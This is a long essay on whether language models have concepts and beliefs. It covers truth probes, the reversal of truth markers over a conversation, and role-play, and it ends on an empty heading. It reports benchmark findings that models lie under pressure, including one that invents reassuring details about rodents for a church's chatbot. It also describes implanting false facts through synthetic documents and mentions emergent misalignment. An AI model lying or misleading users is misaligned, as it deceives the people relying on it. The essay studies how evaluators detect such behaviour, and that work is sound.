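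Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They give two reasons why this weakens trust in the output. First, success on many questions can't show whether the answers came from a good general mechanism or from many shortcuts. Second, other mechanisms may override a good one. Researchers have found a mechanism that correctly handles the logical form of simple arguments, yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, for example that all apples are vegetation and all vegetation is an institution. This happens because mechanisms that respond to the argument's content override the one that responds to its form.

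One could reply that people also combine rules of thumb and judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts, but say that people, unlike models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. This is a fair description of scientists at their best, but people often fail to do it, and it doesn't establish that models can't do anything similar.

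The committee comparison also looks less apt since the work on the global workspace. If many mechanisms read from the same state for France, they are not operating independently, at least when the task calls for flexible reasoning. But a shared state doesn't direct the mechanisms or ensure that the best one determines the output.

What Beckmann and Queloz say about trust doesn't carry over directly to concepts. Someone who rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is silly has made a mistake about what follows from "all", but we don't conclude that she lacks the concept unless she can never see the mistake. A motley mix of mechanisms makes it harder to predict when a model will use the abilities it has, so it may make attributing a concept riskier, but it doesn't alone make the attribution false.

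### Can heuristics explain robust success?

Yetman offers a test for when a shortcut is good enough. Like Millière and Buckner, Yetman expects a representation to carry information that affects what the system does, but adds that using this information must make robust behaviour possible. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances.

Yetman's example is Maha, who is driving home from work when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school on the way. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she gets there, she may have used a map, on paper or in her head, or she may have taken every right turn out of habit, in a town where that happens to lead to the school from any starting point. We can't tell which from her arrival alone. If we blocked one of the turns or moved her to another town, the habit would fail, while a driver with a good map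 of each place could still find the way.

When asked whether one sentence follows from another, BERT, a language model from 2018, tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" implies "Claire introduced Bill to Ann". The rule worked well on standard tests, but in 2019 McCoy and colleagues built a test on which it gave wrong answers, and BERT failed it.

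Heuristics can sometimes explain robust success. Yetman points out that behaviour is robust only relative to some range of situations, and which range matters depends on what we want to explain. The word-matching rule is a good explanation of why BERT did well on the standard tests, but BERT's failure on the new test counts heavily against the claim that it understood when one sentence follows from another. Attributing a concept to a system is a claim about a wide range of uses, so one narrow rule will rarely support it.

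A collection of narrow rules can cover many more cases than any single rule in it, as the routes for adding 36 and 59 illustrate. Yetman's test should therefore apply to the whole collection. It would be a mistake to conclude that a model can't add because its estimate of 92 was wrong, or that Othello-GPT can't follow the game because the rule about A4 doesn't cover H8.

The test is harder to run when either of two mechanisms would be enough to produce the answer. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once, so preventing only one would not have saved it. Kamath and colleagues suspected that attention heads can similarly compensate for one another. Unlike the fire, a model can be rerun on the same input, so researchers can disable each mechanism separately and then both together. If the model fails only when they disable both,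 it has two sufficient causes for one answer. A strict common cause requirement would count this against the model, even though the spare mechanism makes its success more robust.

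## Evidence on beliefs: internal markers of truth that shift with context

A model could represent France the same way across contexts and still have no belief about its capital. One way to have such a belief would be to mark "Paris is the capital of France" internally as true and rely on that mark when answering. Since 2022, researchers have found directions in models' activations that separate true sentences from false ones, often very accurately. But a direction that picks out true sentences can pick out false ones when the context changes.

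### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what such a mark would have to do to count as belief-like. They look inside the model because they think its behaviour tells us too little. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. (Models that plan and act on a computer now give observers more behaviour to interpret than the chatbots of 2024 did.) They propose four standards, which a state can meet to different degrees:

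- accuracy: the marks are mostly right about things the model ought to know, since beliefs are supposed to help explain its success;
- coherence: the marks are logically consistent, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning;
- uniformity: truth has the same representation, and the same decoding rule reads it, whatever the subject;
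- use: the model relies on the marks, along with other information, to work out what to write.

Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing how the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammatical number, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims, and true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

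Uniformity requires recurrence, because the same decoding rule has to work everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein interpret this strictly. They would count two rules if a model stored truth along the same line for every subject but put true sentences at one end for cities and at the other end for numbers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that a probe trained on statements about ecology do about as well on statements about geography.

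The reason for this standard is mostly practical. Researchers have to train a probe on sentences whose truth is settled, such as sentences about cities, but they want to use it where they don't know the answer, for example to check a model's stated reasons for recommending a job candidate. The probe therefore has to work on topics it wasn't trained on.

A model could therefore fail the standard and still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They also let the standard depend on the methods available. For instance, the truth of more complex sentences is easier to read at later layers, and a method that predicted which layer to use for each sentence could still count as uniform. Uniformity also doesn't require a single cause, since one rule may read a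 state that the model uses in only some tasks, as with the Spanish passage.

The four standards apply to a model at a particular time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether its beliefs must also be stable over a conversation, though they suggest some beliefs should perhaps survive most new information.

### Why the first probes failed on "not"

The standards grew out of the failure of two earlier methods. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its denial consistently get opposite truth values. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on sentences labelled true or false, and it did very well on their data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that neither generalised even in very basic ways.

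Azaria and Mitchell's data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Burns's method cannot distinguish truth from the many other properties that are consistent in the way it requires, such as being believed by most Westerners.

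Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that truth seemed to lie along different directions even for closely related statements, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained much of this with two directions, a general one for truth and another whose meaning depends on whether the statement contains a negation. In simplified form, a probe's score for a statement is then

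score = *t* × (*G* + *n* × *P*)

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *n* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and *G* and *P* are the amounts that the probe picks up from the general direction and the negation-dependent one.

Suppose a probe trained only on affirmative statements has *G* = 1 and *P* = 2. It gives affirmative truths a score of 3 and affirmative falsehoods −3, so it looks perfect. But it gives negated truths −1 and negated falsehoods 1, which is backwards. The model still marks truth consistently along the general direction, and the error arises because the probe mixes that signal with a second one. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn to ignore the second signal. Othello-GPT's representation of the board likewise looked disorganised until researchers tested for the right property.

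Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but before post-training several of the models didn't use this information in their answers, so it failed the standard of use. Post-training fixed this, and from the middle layers onward the fix was located at the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer.

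### How recent models do

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards, using linear probes trained on the vectors that each layer passes to the next and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which supports use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that worked consistently across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do.

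The result on coherence fits the finding in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) that models' degrees of belief are rarely exactly coherent but generally need only modest adjustment to become so. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so this imperfection is no great obstacle to attributing beliefs to models.

The result on uniformity is limited because a direction that works for many subjects may still stop working when other text comes before the sentence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how probes respond to preceding sentences. Some changes in the probes' outputs are appropriate. For example, after reading that a shop has painted all its bananas blue, a model should be more likely to treat the claim that the banana on the counter is blue as true. But the outputs often also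 changed after sentences that should have made no difference. When the researchers moved a premise along the truth direction, the model's state for the conclusion could move too, which suggests that such directions play some part in how models draw inferences. A model can therefore use a state in inference even when a fixed rule for reading that state is unreliable.

### A marker that reverses during a conversation

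Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the clearest failure of a fixed rule in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one to make the opposite answer correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand and balanced the sets so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes".

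Some of the questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences). The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, with the answer already filled in as "Yes" or "No", and recorded its activations as it processed that word. This let them see how the model represented answers it would not have given. They then trained a linear classifier on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the rest for testing.

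To summarise the results, they calculated a margin:

margin = sum over *i* of [φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*⁺) − φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*⁻)]

Here φ is the classifier's score, *qᵢ* is a question, *aᵢ*⁺ is its factual answer and *aᵢ*⁻ is its non-factual answer. In a made-up example with two questions, the factual answers score 2 and 1 at the start of a conversation, and the non-factual answers score −2 and −1. The margin is (2 + 2) + (1 + 1) = 6. If the factual answers later score −1 and −2, and the non-factual answers score 1 and 0, the margin is (−1 − 1) + (−2 − 0) = −4. A negative margin means that the classifier gives the non-factual answers a higher total score than the factual ones.

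If the conversation had only lowered every score by 3, the margin would still be 6. Laubrock likewise argues that, for judges in general, a bias towards one answer shifts all the evidence equally, so it can't reverse the order. In one of the conversations, all answers did drift somewhat towards "non-factual", but the reversal was still clear.

Before turning to real conversations, Lampinen and colleagues ran a test they called opposite day. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies include the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After three turns, the margin on new science questions was negative, and a similar classifier for ethical questions reversed too. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions also fell from 99% to 11.8%.

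This suggested that the classifier had learned to identify the answer the situation called for rather than the factual one. The researchers therefore trained a new classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. To succeed, it had to find a direction that marked the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it. They used this classifier for the main experiments.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, as if it had. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and ends by describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern:

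| Correct answers to questions about | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras conversation is clearer evidence than the one about consciousness, because people disagree about which answers about a model's consciousness are correct. The reversal is also unlikely to be a general failure of the classifier in long conversations, since the classifier still worked on generic questions at the end of both.

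Several variations help to show when the marker reverses:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the change was similar.
- In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a model that becomes conscious had more effect, but much less than the conversations.
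- When the user ended the chakras conversation by saying that it had been an evaluation, and the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin for chakras questions moved partly back.
- The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and there was little change in the version with 4 billion.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model along a different direction, taken from a point just before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes" or "No". With no earlier conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, it had roughly the same effect before and after the conversation. So an intervention that worked in one long conversation can have the opposite effect in another.

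The researchers admit that the steering results don't show whether the reversed marker causes anything, because they read it after the answer had appeared. The marker fails the standard of uniformity because it reverses within a conversation, but it is unclear whether it meets the standard of use. They tested only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. They repeated only the opposite-day test on another model, Qwen3 14B, whose "factuality" and "ethics" directions also reversed.

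### Four explanations

The reversal has at least four possible explanations: the model changed its belief, it was playing a role, the direction never represented truth, or the model kept one belief that is realised by different internal states in different contexts. Some of these could be true together. For example, the model might have been playing a role while the direction marked what its character believes.

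The staged argument about consciousness makes it less plausible that Gemma changed its mind about chakras, though that is a natural reading because its answers changed along with the marker. In the staged argument, the margin followed the speaker. On the standard account of learning, someone who learns *E* should move from her old probabilities *P*₀ to *P*₁ = *P*₀(· | *E*). A new argument from the other side might be part of *E*, but which side she has to speak for next is not evidence about whether models are conscious. The speed of the change is not a good objection to calling it a change of mind, because a model has only its weights and the text in front of it, and a good reasoner would change her view within a turn if the text contained real evidence.

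Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the model was playing a role. This explains why the margin followed the speaker, and why stories had less effect, since a model that writes a story about a conscious machine isn't speaking as one. They also cite the similar effect of replayed and self-written conversations, but that seems like weak evidence to me. A model's activations depend on the text, not on who wrote it, so under any of the four explanations we would expect similar texts to have similar effects.

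Role-play elsewhere seems to leave truth markers almost unchanged, which is a harder problem for this explanation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin in 1882. They used the models' internal states to score false claims that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, on a scale where 0 is typical of falsehoods and 1 of truths. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice, it claimed the character's identity 98% of the time, but its internal scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05.

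The model's behaviour was consistent with the probe's results. After it asserted one of these false claims, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. When follow-up questions depended on the false claim, it relied on the claim in only about a third of its answers. In this case we can say with some confidence that the model didn't believe what it said.

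Several differences between the two studies might explain their results. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at a "Yes" or "No", while Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a complete statement. The statements appeared in the user's turn, but the results hardly changed when the researchers moved them to the model's own turn, so the choice of speaker probably isn't the explanation. The models also differ, and a conversation in which a model gradually takes on the role of a god through its own replies may affect it more than an instruction to be Darwin. Running both probes on the same conversations would help identify the cause.

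A model may also be able to distinguish a character's view from its own without storing the two differently. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks, and "red" when asked about the cup. The researchers found that the models used one kind of slot for the colour and a separate mechanism to select whose view to report. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they moved the contents of the slot from one question to the other, which shifted the answer 87–95% of the way to the transplanted value. The slot apparently didn't mark whether the colour was Anna's opinion or the truth. If role-play works in the same way, a probe that reads only the slot can't tell a character's opinion from the model's own.

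Another possibility is that the direction never represented truth. There is some reason to suspect this, since researchers have repeatedly found that truth probes were tracking a property that merely coincided with truth in their data. One candidate here is "true according to whoever is speaking". With no earlier conversation, the speaker is a well-informed assistant, so this coincides with the truth. On opposite day, the speaker says the opposite of what he thinks, but still thinks that the sun is larger, so a direction that tracked his opinions would pass that test. In the chakras conversation, the speaker believes in chakras, and the marker reverses for chakras but not for sound in a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this candidate, but it fits their main results and would explain why opposite day was not a strict enough control.

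The remaining explanation is that the model's belief stays the same and only its internal form changes. Negated statements show that this can happen. A probe's reading can reverse on them while the model still tracks the truth, and someone who knows whether a sentence contains "not" can correct for the reversal. Opposite day might be another example, because a model that reliably gives the opposite of the real answer has presumably kept track of the real one. A representationalist could accept this explanation, since her view requires a representation with the right content, but it need not be the same representation every time.

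The least convincing explanation of the chakras conversation is that Gemma kept its view and only stored it differently. We would then expect its answers to stay the same, but it got every question about chakras wrong. If Gemma kept its view but didn't express it, the changed answers need another explanation, and the obvious one is that it was playing a role.

### What would separate them

Lampinen and colleagues' data aren't enough to decide between these explanations, but further experiments on the same conversations could be. The table shows what each result would suggest.

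| Finding after the chakras conversation | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| The model defends its new view, relies on it in advice and plans, and keeps it when the user asks it to drop any role | The belief changed |
| The new view disappears as soon as the role ends | The model was playing a role |
| Another fixed direction separates true answers from false ones throughout, even in conversations that the researchers didn't use to find it | The original direction never represented truth |
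| No fixed direction does this, but a rule that takes account of the kind of conversation does, and the model still relies on its old view | One belief has different realisations |

The chakras conversation was not a neutral test of dropping the role, because the final turn told the model that it was under evaluation and asked it to report anything problematic, which invited it to play a critic. The margin for chakras questions only partly recovered, and the margin for generic questions fell somewhat, which none of the four explanations obviously predicts. A more neutral test would be to change the subject and later ask the model for help with a decision that depends on the disputed fact, such as whether to see a doctor about a pain or have a chakra treatment.

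Sturgeon and colleagues also found a deeper change in emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad material, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. In the version of Llama trained this way, false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the scale. Across a wider range of false claims, the model defended 56% when challenged and relied on 82% when answering follow-up questions. If Gemma behaved like this after the chakras conversation, it would be more natural to say that its belief had changed, at least for the rest of the conversation, whereas a role would be the better explanation if it behaved like the Llama model trained to sound like Darwin.

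A fixed probe can also miss a real change. Sturgeon and colleagues used a more intensive method, Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook. Afterwards, a probe retrained on the new model gave lower scores to modern truths the character would have rejected. The original probe didn't detect this change because the truth direction had rotated. The model's behaviour supported the retrained probe's result: it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Unlike a conversation, this training changed the model's weights, but the example shows why researchers should try a new probe before concluding that a marker is gone.

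However, a probe retrained for every context can succeed even if the model encodes the information differently in each one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes models that read long sequences generated by random processes with hidden states. "Belief state" is a technical term for the probabilities of the hidden states, given the symbols so far. A linear probe trained on 1,000 positions in a sequence recovered these probabilities well at the other 4,000. But each sequence had its own probe, so the result shows that the information is available within each sequence, but not that one probe would work for all of them.

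For the same reason, anyone who says that the same belief can be realised differently in different contexts must know in advance how to read the marker in each one. With negation, this is easy, because we can see whether a sentence contains "not". But if a researcher reverses the reading only when the model's answers are wrong, she can make any marker agree with any belief. She has to identify the context by something that doesn't depend on the disputed answer, such as who is speaking, and test this method on new conversations. Otherwise, an evaluator checking whether a model lies could explain away every lie as a change of format.

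Interventions could then test whether the reversed marker affects the model's behavior. Researchers would have to change the marker while the model still has a task to complete, for instance after it has read a claim about chakras but before it gives advice that depends on the claim. If the marker has kept its function and only changed its form, pushing it in the reversed direction should now affect the advice as the original push did before the conversation. If neither push affects the advice, the marker may be only a trace of the conversation, and its reversal would be little evidence of what the model believes.

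## How evaluators can justify an attribution when no single state recurs

Suppose a honey company's chatbot tells a father that honey is safe for his nine-month-old daughter. This is false, because honey can give babies botulism. If the chatbot believed honey was safe for her, it made a mistake that better information might correct. But if it believed honey was dangerous and said otherwise to make a sale, it lied, and better information won't help. So an evaluator who wants to call the answer a lie has to say what the chatbot believed. Reading an internal marker of truth isn't enough to settle this, because such markers can reverse during a conversation.

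### Why lies are hard to label

A system engages in strategic deception when it tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector for this, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples, because each label depends on a claim about what the model believes and wants.

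Some deception involves no beliefs about the victim. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably resembles the opossum. It has learned a response to a name and may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

Role-play causes a second problem. In one test scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether his documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him they were, but also described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with him. It seemed to be writing fiction, and a false statement in fiction isn't a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from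 real applications. They admit that a model might not think about how realistic a scenario is until someone asks.

The third problem is that a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it described itself as Qwen. This contradicts what it says in other conversations, so an evaluator might label it a lie. But Gemini usually stuck to the claim unless the researchers gave it convincing evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When they instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it identified as Gemini again once they said it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its answer honest. They doubt that Gemini was only following instructions, because "pretend" is also an instruction and had a weaker effect. This argument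 isn't decisive, since a model might treat "You are Qwen" as an instruction to keep up the identity whatever the user says.

In a neutral conversation, an evaluator can learn a good deal about what a model believes by asking the same question in several ways. This may not work when she suspects a lie, because a model that is maintaining a lie will make its other answers consistent with it. She then has to rely on what the model says and does in other contexts, and assume that it believes the same thing in this one.

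Like Dennett, Smith and colleagues attribute beliefs where this helps to predict behaviour, which is easier when we know what the agent wants. We can usually guess what animals want, since most want food and safety. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. And a model that only talks can't reveal a lie by acting against its words.

### Asking the same thing in several ways

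The secret service scenario comes from a large test of honesty by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They say a model lies if it states something that differs from its belief and intends someone to accept the statement as true.

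The researchers used 1,500 examples, each about one checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They first gave the model a prompt that created a reason to say something false. In separate conversations, they asked about the same proposition three times without pressure, and if it had a yes-or-no answer, they added two indirect questions. Another language model then identified the answer in each response. If the answers given without pressure disagreed, the researchers recorded that the model had no belief and did not count its statement as a lie.

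The researchers tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among ten prominent ones, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it whether its answer had been true, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so the researchers could attribute a belief to them in more cases.

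The "no belief" category is sensible because it keeps evaluators from accusing a model of contradicting a view it never consistently held. But consistent answers to neutral questions justify only a modest attribution. Ren and colleagues say that a model which believes Paris is the capital of France will also use that belief when it gives directions to the capital, but their procedure uses only questions. A model with one mechanism for answering questions and an unconnected one for planning routes could pass every check.

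The procedure also assumes that a belief expressed in a neutral conversation persists under pressure, which Smith and colleagues doubt. GPT-4o's admissions support this assumption a little, but an actor who has stepped out of a role would also say that his lines were false. The attribution has even less support in the secret service scenario. Scenarios of this type have no neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts, so evaluators who apply the label must assume that the model believes the prompt.

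Smith and colleagues also found that the labels can miss lies. In one example, a visitor asks a church's chatbot whether the staff know about any rodents. The model makes up reassuring details about where the rodents are, but the procedure labels its answer honest because it correctly says that the staff know about them, which is the proposition being tested. Such errors matter more for deciding whether a particular answer was a lie than for comparing models, which was Ren and colleagues' main aim.

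### Giving a model a belief and seeing how far it spreads

Another way to study belief is to change a fact in a model and see what else changes. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally tested whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is paraphrased, and whether unrelated facts stay the same, as Budding suggests. Some newer tests also check consequences of the edited fact. Others use natural questions and longer answers, where edits often work less well.

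An edit can pass the traditional checks without changing anything like a belief. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on four datasets, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one example, they edited a model to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The edited model completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When they instead edited the model with the sentence that her mother language is *not* English, it still completed both prompts with "English". The edit seems to have linked her name to the word "English" regardless of the rest of the sentence. All nine methods failed in this way on all four datasets.

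Part of this failure may come from the models rather than the edits, since small models can be bad at negation. The test counts against an edit only if the model handled "not" correctly before the edit. A second result is harder to blame on the models. When Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether the new fact was true or false, all the editing methods did much worse than when the models had to supply the new word.

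This division between supplying a fact and judging a statement of it also appears in the popular version of the banana story, but it doesn't show that the model's original belief was divided in the same way. Liu and colleagues point out that an editing method searches for the smallest change that produces the desired output, so it may create a shortcut that the model never used. The model might have represented the original fact with one state or several.

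In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, an edit can fail partway through the reasoning. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes edited models that produce the right next word but then return to the old fact as they reason, or make up a plausible explanation to keep their reasoning coherent. *CRANE* (2026) reports related problems in reasoning models that also handle images, and notes that the standard measures can't detect these problems because they score only the answer.

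Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, carried out the broadest test of this kind. They tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were hard for the model to rule out, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. (In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance.) The researchers compared three methods:

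- prompting, where they told the model the false fact in the most convincing way they could find;
- AlphaEdit, which makes small, targeted changes to the weights;
- synthetic document finetuning, where they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treated the fact as true.

They then tested how deeply the model had taken in each fact. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Some of these tasks never mention baking temperatures, but a model that believed the claim should answer them differently. They also challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it really believed, by asking it to find the errors in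 a text based on the false fact, and by having another model argue against it for four turns.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout and often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompted models used most of the false facts in tasks and estimates but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on documents both used and defended the facts, except for some of the most absurd ones. In a separate test on a reasoning model, more thinking time made almost no difference.

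A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked the model to find what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. We would not expect both results from a model that believed the law, or from one that didn't, so an evaluator should report the results for the two elicitation conditions separately.

Slocum and colleagues used language models to judge the answers and left out ambiguous ones, so their figures cover only the clear answers. The training documents came from long descriptions of a world in which the fact was true, and those descriptions included some of its consequences, so a model that seems to infer a consequence may sometimes be recalling one it read. Recall is less likely to explain remote effects, such as a belief about gravity changing the model's estimate of the chance of finding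 planets around other stars.

Holding on to a claim under challenge also may not always count in favour of belief. In the debates, the other model was right and often had good arguments, and the trained models sometimes tried to convert it. Someone who believed that cakes bake at 450°F ought to reconsider on hearing that nearly every recipe says 350°F. Evaluators should therefore distinguish mere pressure, which a believer can resist, from evidence, which she ought to take into account. This distinction also helps to separate belief from a similar state.

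### Believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose

An engineer designing a bridge may assume in all her calculations that every lorry crossing it will be full, although she thinks most will be half empty. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it.

Friedman and Duede apply this distinction to language models. They say that beliefs stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, while acceptances depend on the practical stakes. To find out which state someone is in, we can vary the evidence and the stakes one at a time. If the engineer moves from designing the bridge to estimating the toll revenue, she will stop assuming that the lorries are full, although she has learned nothing new about lorries.

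Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers could use probes to distinguish belief from acceptance. If a model accepted a claim without believing it, its internal state could still influence what it wrote, occur across many subjects and fit reasonably well with its other states, so it might meet many of the standards that researchers use for belief. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false could pick up either state. Researchers would need training examples that separate the two, and Friedman and Duede say that working out how to design them would be a research project in itself.

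Slocum and colleagues' results support this doubt, at least for ordinary truth probes. These probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true, whether they came from a prompt or from training on documents. Yet the prompted models often dropped the facts when told to say what they really believed, as a person might after accepting them only for the task. An evaluator who relied on the probes would have treated the two cases alike.

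Probes can still be useful here. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to tell implanted false facts from true ones, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes identified most of the implanted facts as false, but failed to do so for the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference in representation needn't mean disbelief, since it may come from quirks of the invented documents. To interpret such a probe, an evaluator must know what the model does with the facts. Friedman and Duede are therefore right that behaviour has to come first, but it doesn't follow that probes can never help to separate belief from acceptance.

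When a model's beliefs are fragmented, a change from one context to the next does not prove that the model merely accepted a claim rather than believing it. The evaluator has to find out what the change depends on. If the model relies on the claim whenever doing so serves the task and drops it otherwise, this looks like acceptance. If the change depends on whether the question contains a certain cue, such as the words "true or false", fragmentation is the better explanation.

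### Behaviour in varied settings

Friedman and Duede propose starting with what models do in many different settings. They suggest varying a model's training, its standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and the earlier text in the conversation.

One example is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues. They asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and observed the models' choices, such as whether they picked disposable or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the subject, faced attempts to persuade them, or read about it. When the researchers repeated the test, the models' stated views had changed significantly, and their choices had changed accordingly.

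A model whose choices follow its stated views gives better evidence of belief than one that only answers questions, because the evaluator can check its words against its actions. But the study doesn't show whether the models believed their new views or had merely accepted them for the rest of the conversation. Friedman and Duede don't claim that it does. They say one can state the result without mentioning belief, and that the result still helps people decide how far to trust a model after a long conversation.

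Evaluators can justify an attribution with severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false claim would almost certainly fail it. Asking a honey company's chatbot whether a baby can eat honey is not a severe test of what it knows about honey, since it might say no whenever "baby" and "honey" occur together. A better test is to ask whether the baby's grandmother can have honey in her tea, because a chatbot that relied on the two words would wrongly say no.

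Friedman and Duede accept that their method is limited. A model's behavior in one setting doesn't necessarily predict its behavior in another, so evaluators should conclude only what their evidence supports. This is reasonable advice, but it makes lying hard to establish, because evaluators who say a model lied must attribute to it in one setting a belief they identified in another.

### Could it all be shortcuts?

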